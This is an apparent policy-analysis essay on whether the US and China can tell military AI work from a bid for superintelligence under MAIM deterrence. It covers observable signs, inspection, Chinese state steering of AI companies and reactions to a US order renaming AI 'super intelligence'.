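| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: states accept limited inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: a "dead zone" where almost every attempt failed |

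Two years later, the same researchers placed AI in the dead zone in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. They also expect AI to make military and civilian versions of other technologies harder to tell apart. For example, an uncrewed warship needs no cabins or life support, so it can look much more like a cargo vessel.

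Their scheme doesn't quite fit the distinguishability argument, though. It separates military from civilian use, while a rival watching the Pentagon may have to tell apart two military programmes, one meant to sort drone footage and one meant to secure lasting dominance. Better labelling of military AI wouldn't settle that, because outsiders who know that a data centre belongs to the Pentagon still wouldn't know what is being trained there.

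This second distinction looks hard to draw using Vaynman and Volpe's four features. The chips and buildings look the same, and engineers may start both programmes from the same general model. They can switch a cluster from answering analysts' questions to training a new model by changing its software, which leaves little for a satellite to see. Deployment is a more useful clue, because an army spreads finished models across many headquarters while a bid for superintelligence would probably concentrate chips at a few enormous sites, though commercial AI companies also concentrate their chips.

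The argument that a rival could not tell the two apart is better supported by the military's integration of AI than by the appearance of data centres. AI data centres looked alike before the Pentagon became a customer, but military use has made it riskier to let foreign inspectors inside. An inspector at a purely commercial site might steal trade secrets, but one who could examine a system used by the NSA might learn which foreign networks the agency can enter. Each new military use gives officials another reason to refuse inspection, even if the company's research has not changed.

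In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe assumed that commercial pressure would keep AI breakthroughs fairly public and prevent comprehensive classification. This assumption has mostly held so far. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but the public knew that it existed and roughly what it could do. The assumption would fail if governments began to classify training methods and results, or if companies kept their best models for internal use long after finishing them.

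### What a satellite, a spy or a library can show

**Chips and electricity** are the hardest things to hide. Frontier training takes buildings full of processors. These give off so much heat that Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt a state could easily put them underground. Satellites can see cooling equipment, power lines and construction, and import records may show who bought the chips. An analyst can use this evidence to estimate a site's capacity, but not to determine what the site is used for. The same processors can train a model, answer thousands of officers' questions with a finished one, or run a fleet of AI researchers, each of which is a running copy of a model.

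Power consumption might give a rival some clues, because a training run makes many chips work in step, while demand from office workers rises and falls with the day. Software agents that work through the night would weaken that daily pattern. Companies also train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks, which looks more like ordinary use than older training methods did.

**Hardened sites** seem more suspicious, since companies don't fortify the data centres that run consumer chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardens its AI facilities against attack and refuses all demands for transparency and talks, its rivals will have ample confirmation of belligerent intentions. A general would object that every important military system needs protection. If commanders plan battles with a model, an enemy will target the computers that run it, whether or not it suspects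 a bid for superintelligence.

Two RAND researchers recommend such protection as a way to keep the peace. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists hardening, concealment and spare capacity among the ways to convince an enemy that an attack would fail. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would disperse and hide parts of the US AI system so that no rival could hope to disable it. A government that followed this advice purely for defence would still show one of the signs that MAIM's supporters associate with a bid for dominance. Mueller points out that a state can't both make itself as safe as possible from attack and reassure rivals by staying vulnerable.

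**Cleared staff** are weak evidence of a bid for superintelligence if they only install and repair models on secret networks. Requiring clearances for the people who design and train the next general model would be much stronger evidence, because ordinary military use doesn't require that. Beijing would probably notice if the requirement caused Chinese researchers to leave suddenly. No frontier company is known to have imposed one, so the sign is still informative. It would become less so if companies began vetting their researchers simply to protect model weights from theft.

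**Researchers who stop publishing** can reveal a secret programme, as they did with the original Manhattan Project. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause, and he wanted to see how foreign colleagues had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that their countries were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His reasoning was sound, though his letter was not the government's only evidence, because Soviet spies had already reported British work on a bomb.

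The inference was sound because the silence was so unusual. Fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and physicists had published many papers on it in 1939. Other war work, such as radar, could explain why a few physicists stopped publishing, but hardly why a whole subject disappeared from the journals.

An analyst who used the same method on AI companies, looking for missing papers, would find them missing across the industry. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's design in 2023, citing competition as well as safety, long before its models were used on secret networks. Because companies also keep research secret for commercial reasons, missing papers are weak evidence of a government project. A sudden change might still be evidence of one, for instance if well-known researchers at several competing companies stopped appearing at conferences in the same month.

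Spies could learn more about a rival's AI programme than satellite images or published sources reveal. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry that a regime based on threats of sabotage stays stable only if states can see a great deal of one another's AI projects. Security would have to keep models from terrorists and criminals while remaining weak enough for foreign governments to observe the projects. Classified development would upset that balance by adding guards, background checks and counterintelligence officers. Merging an AI project with the military would therefore hide information that commercial secrecy doesn't.

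Classification has hidden rather little so far, because classified work is still a small part of what the companies do. Government involvement has also made public some information that a private deal between two companies would not have, including the redacted contract papers and the court rulings on Anthropic.

### When a sign stops being evidence

A sign helps a rival identify a bid for superintelligence only if harmless programmes seldom show it. Suppose there are 100 foreign AI programmes, of which ten are real bids for superintelligence and 90 are ordinary military work. The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody knows the true ones. The rival can't tell directly which programmes are bids, but it can see signs of secrecy, and eight of the ten bids show them. Those signs are useful only if few of the 90 military programmes show them too.

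| | Few ordinary programmes look secret | Most ordinary programmes look secret |
|---|---|---|
| Bids that show the signs | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Ordinary programmes that show the signs | 9 of 90 (10%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |
| Chance that a programme with the signs is a bid | 47% | 11% |
| Chance that a programme without the signs is a bid | 2% | 7% |

If few ordinary programmes are secretive, 17 programmes show the signs and eight of them are bids, so the rival's suspicion rises from 10 percent to 47 percent. If many are secretive, 71 programmes show the signs and only eight are bids, so the rival's suspicion rises only to 11 percent, even though the bids behave exactly as before.

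Suppose the rival attacks whenever it thinks the chance of a bid is above 30 percent. When few harmless programmes look secret, it stops eight of the ten bids but also attacks nine of the 90 harmless programmes. When most harmless programmes look secret, it never attacks and misses every bid. If it then lowers its threshold to 10 percent, it attacks 63 of the harmless programmes and still misses two bids.

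The threshold depends on what the rival stands to lose. A threshold of 10 percent suits a rival that considers a successful bid ten times as bad as the consequences of attacking. A rival that considers it fifty times as bad would act on a suspicion of just over 2 percent. It would attack every programme in either column, with or without the signs, so clearer signs of this quality would not protect a harmless one.

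Scholars disagree about how frightened a rival should be. The political scientist James Fearon, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could ever give a state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker couldn't rehearse such a strike in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Leaders who agreed with him would need much stronger evidence before risking a war. Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of being disarmed could start a war as easily as a justified one.

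Unreliable signs weaken deterrence as well as causing mistakes. In the first column, a state that gives up its bid and runs an ordinary programme cuts its chance of being attacked from 80 percent to 10 percent, which is a strong incentive to do so. In the second, with the lower threshold, it cuts the chance only from 80 percent to 70 percent, so it has little reason to hold back because sabotage is likely either way.

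More signs would help only if they were independent. In the second column, a rival would need 11 independent signs, each as weak as this one, before its suspicion passed 30 percent. But guards, staff with security clearances and missing papers tend to appear together, because one classified contract can produce them all. An analyst who counts them as three independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

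### Looking in the wrong place

Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest case that states would misjudge one another's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he accepts much of MAIM's logic but finds four weaknesses in its assumptions about what states would observe.

Chips, computing power and data centres are imperfect measures of progress, he argues, because better algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data can matter just as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in Washington. An agency that counts only chips could miss a breakthrough like that. It could also see a stockpile of chips as evidence of a race to superintelligence when the owner is preparing a national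 cloud service.

Progress might also come faster than spies can report it. If each government fears a sudden breakthrough, it may conclude that its rival is about to strike and that it should strike first. Arnold adds that many laboratories, some with several sites, do the important work. A single state-run project would be easier to monitor because a rival would have only one place to watch, although the state would guard that place better.

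His last difficulty is that spying can increase hostility. If an agent copies a training method to judge how advanced it is, the agent has also stolen it. The target then has good reason to become more secretive and perhaps to spread false information about its progress, and military counterintelligence services would be well equipped to do both. The next foreign assessment will be less accurate as a result.

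The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, contrasts this with how the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, when weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe that the American monopoly had ended until analysts brought further evidence. A new AI model releases no particles that a rival could collect. Its developers may need months of testing to discover what it can do, and a foreign government could take even longer to accept the result.

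In the Kreps collection, Sarah Kreps expects the long period before AGI to be the most dangerous, when states are unsure how far their rivals have got. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Her co-author Miles Brundage disagrees, because speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety. A gradual and secretive merger of military and frontier work could create both problems, because it would prolong the uncertainty without slowing the race.

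### Where could a rival draw the line?

Governments don't need to know each other's intentions if they can agree on a visible act that will bring retaliation. In nuclear deterrence, that act is a nuclear attack, and Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nobody mistakes one for routine activity. AI development involves no comparable act. A state can proceed by "salami slicing", a series of steps each too small to justify an attack.

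Ordinary military work would cross a line based on dangerous abilities almost at once. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Hendrycks and colleagues list highly sophisticated cyberattack among the critical capabilities. The NSA wanted Mythos for something close to that, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend AI for offensive hacking. General models also tend to improve at many things together, so a company that trains one to write better military software may unintentionally make it better at AI research. New tools can also extend a model's abilities after training.

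MIRI also argues that the plan to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage is circular. A rival can't credibly threaten to attack a project for crossing a line unless it can tell when the project has crossed it, and it needs inspections to tell. The rival could instead threaten other targets until inspectors are let in, but MIRI considers that unprecedented and expects states to resist what amounts to blackmail.

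MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see more easily than they can judge a model. Rivals would no longer need to tell military AI from a bid for superintelligence, because both would be restricted, along with much commercial AI. MIRI accepts the delay in AI's benefits, but armed forces that already rely on large models would be much less willing to do so.

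Mazarr goes further and doubts there will be a single threshold. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances and to be far stronger in some fields than others. In an earlier commentary, he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller predicted that states trying to detect the critical moment would watch each other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Gradual progress would make it harder for a state to time an attack, but would also give it less reason to attack, since no single step would give its rival complete dominance. The narrow gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 fits Mazarr's expectation, but doesn't rule out a sudden lead later if one side automates its research first.

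### The reply: automated research is the line

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack even if nobody had proposed a deterrence regime, and that MAIM at least offers warnings, talks and graduated, limited responses. They are right about where the danger comes from, but their reply doesn't show that states would make fewer mistakes under MAIM. It also doesn't settle how much worse those mistakes become when armies rely on the same companies and data centres as the most advanced research.

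MAIM's proponents also insist that it draws a line at intelligence recursion. They say most forecasts have recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to detect and disrupt it. MIRI answers that recursion might move too fast for that, and that waiting until automated researchers are at work leaves almost no margin for error.

Vague red lines can deter too, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, so it is more careful.

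In both examples the attacker is unsure how the other side will respond, which can make it cautious. But everyone can usually establish what happened, such as a power grid failing or an aircraft appearing on radar. With AI, the state making the threat may not know whether its rival has done what it forbade, and this can lead it to attack the wrong programme. To stay well clear of such a vague line, a government might have to give up military AI that Hendrycks and colleagues regard as essential.

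Hendrycks and Khoja hope that a rival would start with limited sabotage, which would show the target that it had gone too far. If the rival had misjudged the programme, this would do less harm than a missile strike. But sabotage can work as a warning only if the target notices it and knows who was responsible. They say elsewhere that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because the risk of disruption deters a state no matter who causes the disruption. That may be true of deterrence, but Washington can't learn what Beijing objects to from a software fault that it can't trace to Beijing.

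Delaney still thinks the threat could work. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance of all three happening. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and he lists the lack of clear red lines among the reasons to doubt that China would carry out such sabotage.

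AI's growing role in research is the most serious test of the proposed line. By late 2026, AI wrote most of the leading companies' code and did a growing share of their research. The companies had not handed over the whole process, but they were gradually moving towards recursion, and outsiders could not easily tell whether people still made the important decisions.

Full autonomy may be too late a point at which to draw the line. Suppose a research project consists of tasks that people do one after another, and AI takes over some of them and finishes them almost instantly. If AI does half the work, the project takes half as long. If it does 90 percent, the project runs ten times as fast, which matches the decade of progress in a year that Hendrycks and colleagues expect. People would still do a tenth of the work, so the research would not be fully autonomous. Real projects would speed up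 less, because experiments take time and computing power, but a state could still gain much of the advantage that rivals fear without crossing the line.

The same calculation partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja. Automating 99 percent of the work instead of 90 percent would raise the speed from ten times to a hundred, so automating the last human tasks would add more speed than automating all the earlier ones. It is therefore reasonable to worry about the end of human involvement, but a company could keep one manager to approve the AI's plans once a week and truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous. Only someone inside the company could tell whether the manager ever refuses a plan. The SAFE AI Act would place American officials there, but a foreign government would have to rely on spies.

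A rival might learn something from company accounts. If a company's sales show that customers use most of its chips, few remain to run large numbers of automated researchers. Classified customers would make this estimate less reliable, because outsiders couldn't tell how much computing they used. In 2026 their known share of spending was too small to hide much. But if the Pentagon reserved a third of a company's chips for undisclosed work, a rival couldn't tell whether they were being used to analyse satellite images or to design the next model.

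In principle, a line drawn at recursive self-improvement would apply regardless of whether the AI had a military use. A secret targeting system would be allowed if people still directed the research behind it. A company that sold only consumer chatbots could cross the line for purely commercial reasons, without any official deciding that it should. If the same company also held secret Pentagon contracts, Beijing would find it hard to tell whether the company or the state had made the decision.

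## How do Washington and Beijing read each other's ties with AI companies?

Washington and Beijing each know one part of the other's ties with AI companies better and have to infer the rest. The Pentagon announces many of its AI contracts, and lawsuits have forced officials and companies to describe their dealings in public, but it is hard to judge how much control the government has gained. In China, laws and national plans openly give the state great power over AI companies, but the companies' work for the armed forces is harder to see. Americans therefore tend to infer from the Chinese state's control that the companies do military work, while Chinese observers can see American companies' military work and infer that the government controls them.

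### How China steers its AI companies

The Cairo Review calls the Chinese arrangement "state steering". Private investors own most of the leading developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models. Officials seldom need to take over a company because they have many other ways to influence it.

Licensing gives Chinese regulators power over what reaches the public. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer Chinese users a chatbot capable of swaying public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. Much of the testing concerns politically forbidden content. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so it can train a new model and use it in its own research without this approval.

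The Chinese state is also a large customer and a supplier of computing power. According to The Cairo Review, the agency that oversees the biggest state-owned companies is pushing them to build more data centres and to support "AI Plus", the national programme to spread AI through industry and public services. The current five-year plan calls for the government to buy computing services and to monitor and allocate computing capacity nationally. A company short of chips has good reason to follow official priorities before anyone orders it to. American export controls worsen that shortage, which gives the officials who allocate chips more influence.

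The Communist Party has its own channels of influence in private companies. Its constitution calls for a party branch in any workplace with three or more party members. The state has also bought small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed entity took 1 percent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained a board seat, much as Trump's golden share gave him power over US Steel.

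Chinese officials also limit travel abroad by some of the country's own AI researchers, a different kind of control from the US clearance rules that keep foreigners out of secret work. Early in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that American officials might detain them as bargaining chips. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

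Steering AI companies can also set back the state's own aims. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from China's Huawei. The attempt failed for technical reasons, and the model was delayed as DeepSeek returned to American Nvidia chips for training. The Cairo Review describes a "paradox of control", in which Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington but can't compel good research. It expects Beijing to consider harsher measures if an indispensable company resisted guidance, a model caused a disaster, war threatened over Taiwan or an American company crossed a dangerous threshold first. Even then, it expects Beijing to tighten licences and compel access before any seizure.

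China's leading AI companies don't clearly amount to a state-run AGI project. The government has strong powers over public releases and some power over staff, but there is less evidence that it sets the companies' research goals. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it trained the model, which a secret national programme would be unlikely to allow.

### Do Chinese companies work for the military?

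China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish some of their purchases. In 2025 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined almost 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms makers and research institutes won the most contracts. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two, about three-quarters were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. Many private Chinese technology companies therefore work for the military, though few of them train frontier models.

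Records that mention particular models are more relevant. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That comparison comes from the system's developers and doesn't measure the quality of the assessments.

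The PLA can use DeepSeek's models without the company's help, because anyone can download them. In a 2024 paper, a team that included members of the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Meta said it had not authorised the use. ChatBIT is not evidence that Meta works for the PLA, and the same caution applies to a Chinese company whose model appears in a tender.

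A US State Department official went further in June 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and probably would continue to. The official cited more than 150 mentions of the company in procurement records of the PLA and related organisations, which Reuters could not verify. A mention might be a contract with DeepSeek or just a requirement that another supplier's software work with DeepSeek's model.

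US blacklists are weaker evidence of military ties than they look. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, which runs WeChat and develops large AI models, to its list of Chinese military companies. The same month the Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, a leading model developer, saying that its research advanced China's military modernisation. Both companies objected. Officials don't have to publish the intelligence behind such decisions, and the legal tests are broad. When the phone maker Xiaomi challenged its Pentagon listing in 2021, the government relied partly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investments in 5G and AI. A judge found the evidence too weak, and the Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list.

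The Cairo Review takes the opposite view, saying there is "no evidence" that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. It contrasts them with American companies, whose models the Pentagon and intelligence agencies openly use. This is an analyst's judgement, and the analyst doesn't describe searching the records. Secrecy could also hide a great deal of such work in China.

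The two views conflict less than they seem to. The tenders, which the buyers wrote for their own suppliers, are good evidence that the PLA wants Chinese commercial models and is trying them out, but poor evidence that the researchers who train those models take orders from the military. The strongest claim, that DeepSeek knowingly helps the armed forces, may be true, but it rests on the word of an anonymous official from a rival government, and the public record doesn't establish it.

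Open-weight models also give the PLA less reason to control a developer than the Pentagon had to press Anthropic. The PLA can do ordinary work with models it has already downloaded, though it would need a company's cooperation to get unreleased ones.

### The American view of Chinese companies

American suspicion of Chinese AI companies rests largely on military-civil fusion, China's national strategy for sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces, and on a 2017 law that requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Many American officials conclude that a Chinese company could not refuse a request from the PLA or the intelligence services, and that they should treat such a company as if it had already agreed.

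American AI companies encourage this view. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and compared the risk of using its products to that of using Huawei's. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the comparison, because DeepSeek had just released a free competitor to its best models. The following month, a House committee on China called DeepSeek a profound threat to US security, citing its handling of Americans' data and its links to Chinese state infrastructure.

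A Chinese company probably can't refuse a request from the security services, since it has no independent court in which to fight an order, and publicly defying one would be very dangerous for its managers. But that doesn't show that the company has received such a request. A government that ignores this difference will regard every Chinese AI company as military, even a harmless one.

Washington has acted on this reading. Its earlier controls mainly targeted chips bound for military buyers, but the rules of October 2022 restricted sales of advanced AI chips to the whole of China. One reason was poor distinguishability, as officials did not believe they could keep chips sold to civilian companies away from the PLA.

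Washington has not consistently acted on its suspicion of Chinese companies' military ties. President Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. In October 2026, ChinaTechNews carried a headline about a $7 billion deal giving Tencent access to AI chips through Oracle's cloud, alongside *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Oracle also supplies the Pentagon's classified networks. Officials who really considered Tencent part of the PLA would have found that arrangement hard to accept.

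### What Chinese officials say

Chinese officials' public statements criticise American military AI without describing American companies as arms of the state. At a press conference on 30 July 2026, a journalist asked whether China was promoting rules on military AI to hold back American research. The state news agency's report, *国防部新闻发言人就近期涉军问题发布消息并答记者问* (Wang, 2026), quotes the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, as opposing the weaponisation of AI and a new arms race. On 24 September another journalist asked him about reports that US forces were using AI widely in operations, and he replied that people must direct military AI and keep weapons under human control (Sina Finance, *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导*, 2026).

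Jiang had been blunter in March, during the war with Iran, when he warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to a loss of control like the one in the film *The Terminator*. He was criticizing the US military's use of AI, and didn't say that Washington was trying to build a superintelligence.

China's foreign ministry talks more about exclusion than about weapons. When journalists asked in August about a reported American plan to tell partner countries that they could not belong to both the American and Chinese AI ecosystems, a spokesman said that China firmly opposed making states take sides, as Dong and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：坚决反对在人工智能问题上搞选边站队*. In September the ministry responded to American AI companies that had called Chinese AI a threat, saying that spreading such stories served nobody's interests, according to China.com's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益 应推动开放包容发展*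 (2026).

These answers are rehearsed, and a government that feared an American bid for superintelligence might have good reason not to say so at a press conference. They show Beijing's public position but are weak evidence of what its intelligence services believe.

### Military writers, scholars and the press

Chinese military researchers have already argued for treating an American company's product as a military target. In 2022, after Ukraine's army began to rely on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, researchers at a Beijing institute that works on satellite tracking published a paper that noted the system's value to the US military and called for ways to disable its satellites, including by physical attack. They were right that Starlink was useful in war. The paper shows that military use can make a commercial network a target even if nobody has concluded that the state controls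 the company that owns it. SpaceX now owns xAI, so the same company also trains frontier models.

According to an essay in The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the Anthropic engineers working at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. The essay names none of these analysts. But a Chinese reader could equally notice that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, sued the US government and stayed in business, none of which would be easy in China.

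At least some Chinese readers had the facts they needed to reach either view. In September, the financial news service Cailian Press (2026) covered the dispute in detail in *美国防部高官公开驳斥AI“末日论”*. The article explained Anthropic's two limits, its victory in California, and why a second designation remained in force. It presented the affair as a conflict between a company and the military rather than a partnership.

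The NSA's use of Mythos gives Beijing a more direct reason for concern. The Cairo Review refers to reports that the agency was using the model to find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. If those reports are right, an American company's research has already been turned against China. But Beijing was accusing the NSA of hacking before Mythos existed. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security said the agency had broken into the centre that keeps the country's official time. A better tool makes the threat more serious, but great powers have long endured such espionage and cyberwarfare without going to war.

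Scholars disagree about who controls whom. In an essay summarised by ChinaTechNews, Jiang Yuhao warns that private technology giants shape government policy through their computing power, donations to universities and defence contracts. This is the reverse of the argument that military contracts give the state control over the companies.

### A misleading name

On 29 September 2026 the US president signed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order that renamed AI. He also posted two pages of it online, and Stanciuc reports that the second carried his signature and those of six company leaders, including Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. This looked like a clear signal of Washington's intentions. Taken literally, the president and the heads of the country's top AI companies had announced the start of the superintelligence era.

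The order changed the words that federal agencies use in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It kept the legal definition of the technology, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Existing regulations, contracts and grants were exempt, so the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies did not change. The order gave officials no new power over companies and no money for research.

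Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The name then came from a social media poll rather than a strategic review. He asked his followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence", according to Stanciuc.

Agencies have applied the order unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that introduces an initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" but then calls the technology AI four times. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old name. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would not use the new term unless it referred to a frontier model close to real superintelligence. The science adviser had 60 days, ending in late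 November, to propose a new definition, but Giella was still giving the old one on 6 December.

Translation into Chinese removes the last clue that the government's term differs in meaning from researchers' "superintelligence". In English, the government writes two capitalised words, while researchers usually write one word in lower case. Chinese has no capital letters, and Chinese writers use 超级智能 for both terms.

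### How China received it

Beijing officially responded to the term "super intelligence" before Trump signed the order adopting it. The US government had used the term in its account of a September summit between the two presidents. Asked about this on 26 September, China's foreign ministry (2026) said it respected the American wording. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the same answer in English. The Chinese military's news site carried the agency's Chinese report, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), without comment. State television was just as neutral after Trump signed the order. In *特朗普签署行政令 美官方将“人工智能”改称为“超级智能”*, Zhang (2026) told viewers what the order required and that existing contracts and regulations would not change.

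Commentators were less polite, but most attributed the order to domestic politics. In *China Youth Daily* (2026), *从特朗普给AI改名说起*, by the head of an institute at a government research centre, compared the order to Trump's renaming of the Gulf of Mexico and the Defense Department. It called the new name an easy way to win attention, quieten discussion of AI's dangers and claim leadership of the technology. In the Communist Party-owned *Global Times* (2026), a researcher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology wrote in *改名“超级智能”也绕不开AI治理* that a new name could not bring a technical leap. The researcher described the term as a political banner under which the White House was gathering technology companies, and added that most US military purchases of AI predated the change.

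Two writers took the order more seriously. Xinzhiyuan's *特朗普签行政令* (2026), an excitedly written article from a popular technology outlet, called it a major strategic turn in the contest over technology. Mei Yang (2026), in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”*, came closest to reading it as a declaration of intent, arguing that Washington was signalling to Americans and foreign competitors that it would now organise AI as a national strategic project. Mei also cited as evidence the "Super Intelligence Force", which Mei likened to the cross-department task groups that Chinese leaders often set up for important goals.

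Even this reading differs considerably from the one MAIM's supporters worry about. Mei regards superintelligence as a technology that doesn't yet exist and thinks the name serves industrial policy. Officials could protect today's AI industry from regulation by assigning the frightening risks to a future superintelligence. Mei sees in the order an intention to compete harder with China, which Washington had announced many times before.

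The order therefore did little visible harm as a false alarm, partly because Trump had renamed so many other things, but it may do more harm by making real warnings harder to notice. An analyst searching American documents for "superintelligence" would once have found few results, most of them worth attention. The results now include a competition for schoolchildren. If an agency did start a bid for superintelligence, hardly anyone would notice even if its budget described the project accurately.

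### Is each side misreading the other?

A Cairo Review essay says the biggest danger is that Washington and Beijing mistake each other's soft nationalization for hard militarization. Supporting this claim requires evidence that each government sees the other's companies as military, that this view is exaggerated, and that it affects what governments do.

There is strong evidence of how Washington views Chinese AI companies. American officials have listed them as military companies and justified trade restrictions on that basis. The evidence of Beijing's view is weaker. According to the essay, Beijing already assumes that the US government and frontier companies have close ties, and may see confirmation in events such as the appointment of a former NSA director to OpenAI's board and American executives' comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but the essay quotes no Chinese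 official or scholar who draws that conclusion, and its account of how Beijing will see the Fable 5 restriction is a prediction.

The commentary published since then supports part of the claim. Mei describes American companies and the state as developing shared interests, and the *Global Times* article says that companies may keep their own opinions but must cooperate with the government's competitive agenda on important matters. But the article also describes an "AI civil war" between the White House and companies such as Anthropic, and doubts that the companies will give up control of important decisions. This is a fairly accurate picture of American soft nationalization, and it is incompatible with mistaking OpenAI for a weapons laboratory.

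Some beliefs that look like misreadings are correct. The Pentagon did refuse to let a supplier's values limit lawful military operations, as the Chinese analysts in the essay supposedly believe, and Chinese companies probably could not refuse the PLA, as American officials believe. The errors are the further inferences that American companies now research whatever the Pentagon wants and that Chinese companies have already become military laboratories. Better information would correct those errors but would not remove the conflict, because each country is using AI to prepare for a possible war with the other.

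Both governments have acted on suspicion of the other's companies, though so far mainly through trade. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a "back door". Members of the US Congress had proposed making exported chips report their location, and Chinese officials feared that an American supplier might act on its government's behalf. Nvidia denied that its chips had a back door. Within weeks Chinese authorities were discouraging the country's companies from buying the H20. No government is known to have sabotaged a foreign AI company because it saw soft nationalization as a bid for superintelligence.

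The trade measures can still produce the fusion that each side fears. American chip controls gave Beijing a reason to ration computing power and push developers towards Huawei, and both steps tied them more closely to the state. American officials can then cite those closer ties to justify keeping the controls. The cycle can continue even if both governments understand each other correctly, because each round makes Chinese companies more dependent on their government.

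## Can military use be kept visibly apart from frontier development?

The United States and China would have less to fear from each other's AI companies if each could check the other's frontier research without inspecting its armed forces. To make that possible, a government could limit what its military buys, give the military its own data centres, or restrict the most dangerous research wherever it takes place. Some researchers would instead put all frontier work into one large project, which they think would be easier to check than several companies with secret contracts.

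### Buying only finished models

An army could buy the models that companies already sell and take no part in training them. Foreign analysts could then study the army's models by using the public versions. A company could publish a digital fingerprint of its public model, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector could check that the military version matches by comparing this code with the fingerprint of the model on a military server, without seeing what officers had asked it.

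The inspector would learn nothing about a different model on another server, so the arrangement would be easy to fake. A company could quietly give an intelligence agency an unreleased model, or let officers influence the next one in private meetings. Even an honest arrangement would not reassure a rival that feared the company's own ambitions.

The Pentagon would also have to give up things it has or wants. It uses military versions of commercial models, its 2025 contracts provide for refining frontier models, and its officials have discussed training on classified data. The greatest loss would probably be in hacking, because once a model is on public sale, defenders can use it to find and fix the flaws an attacker hoped to exploit.

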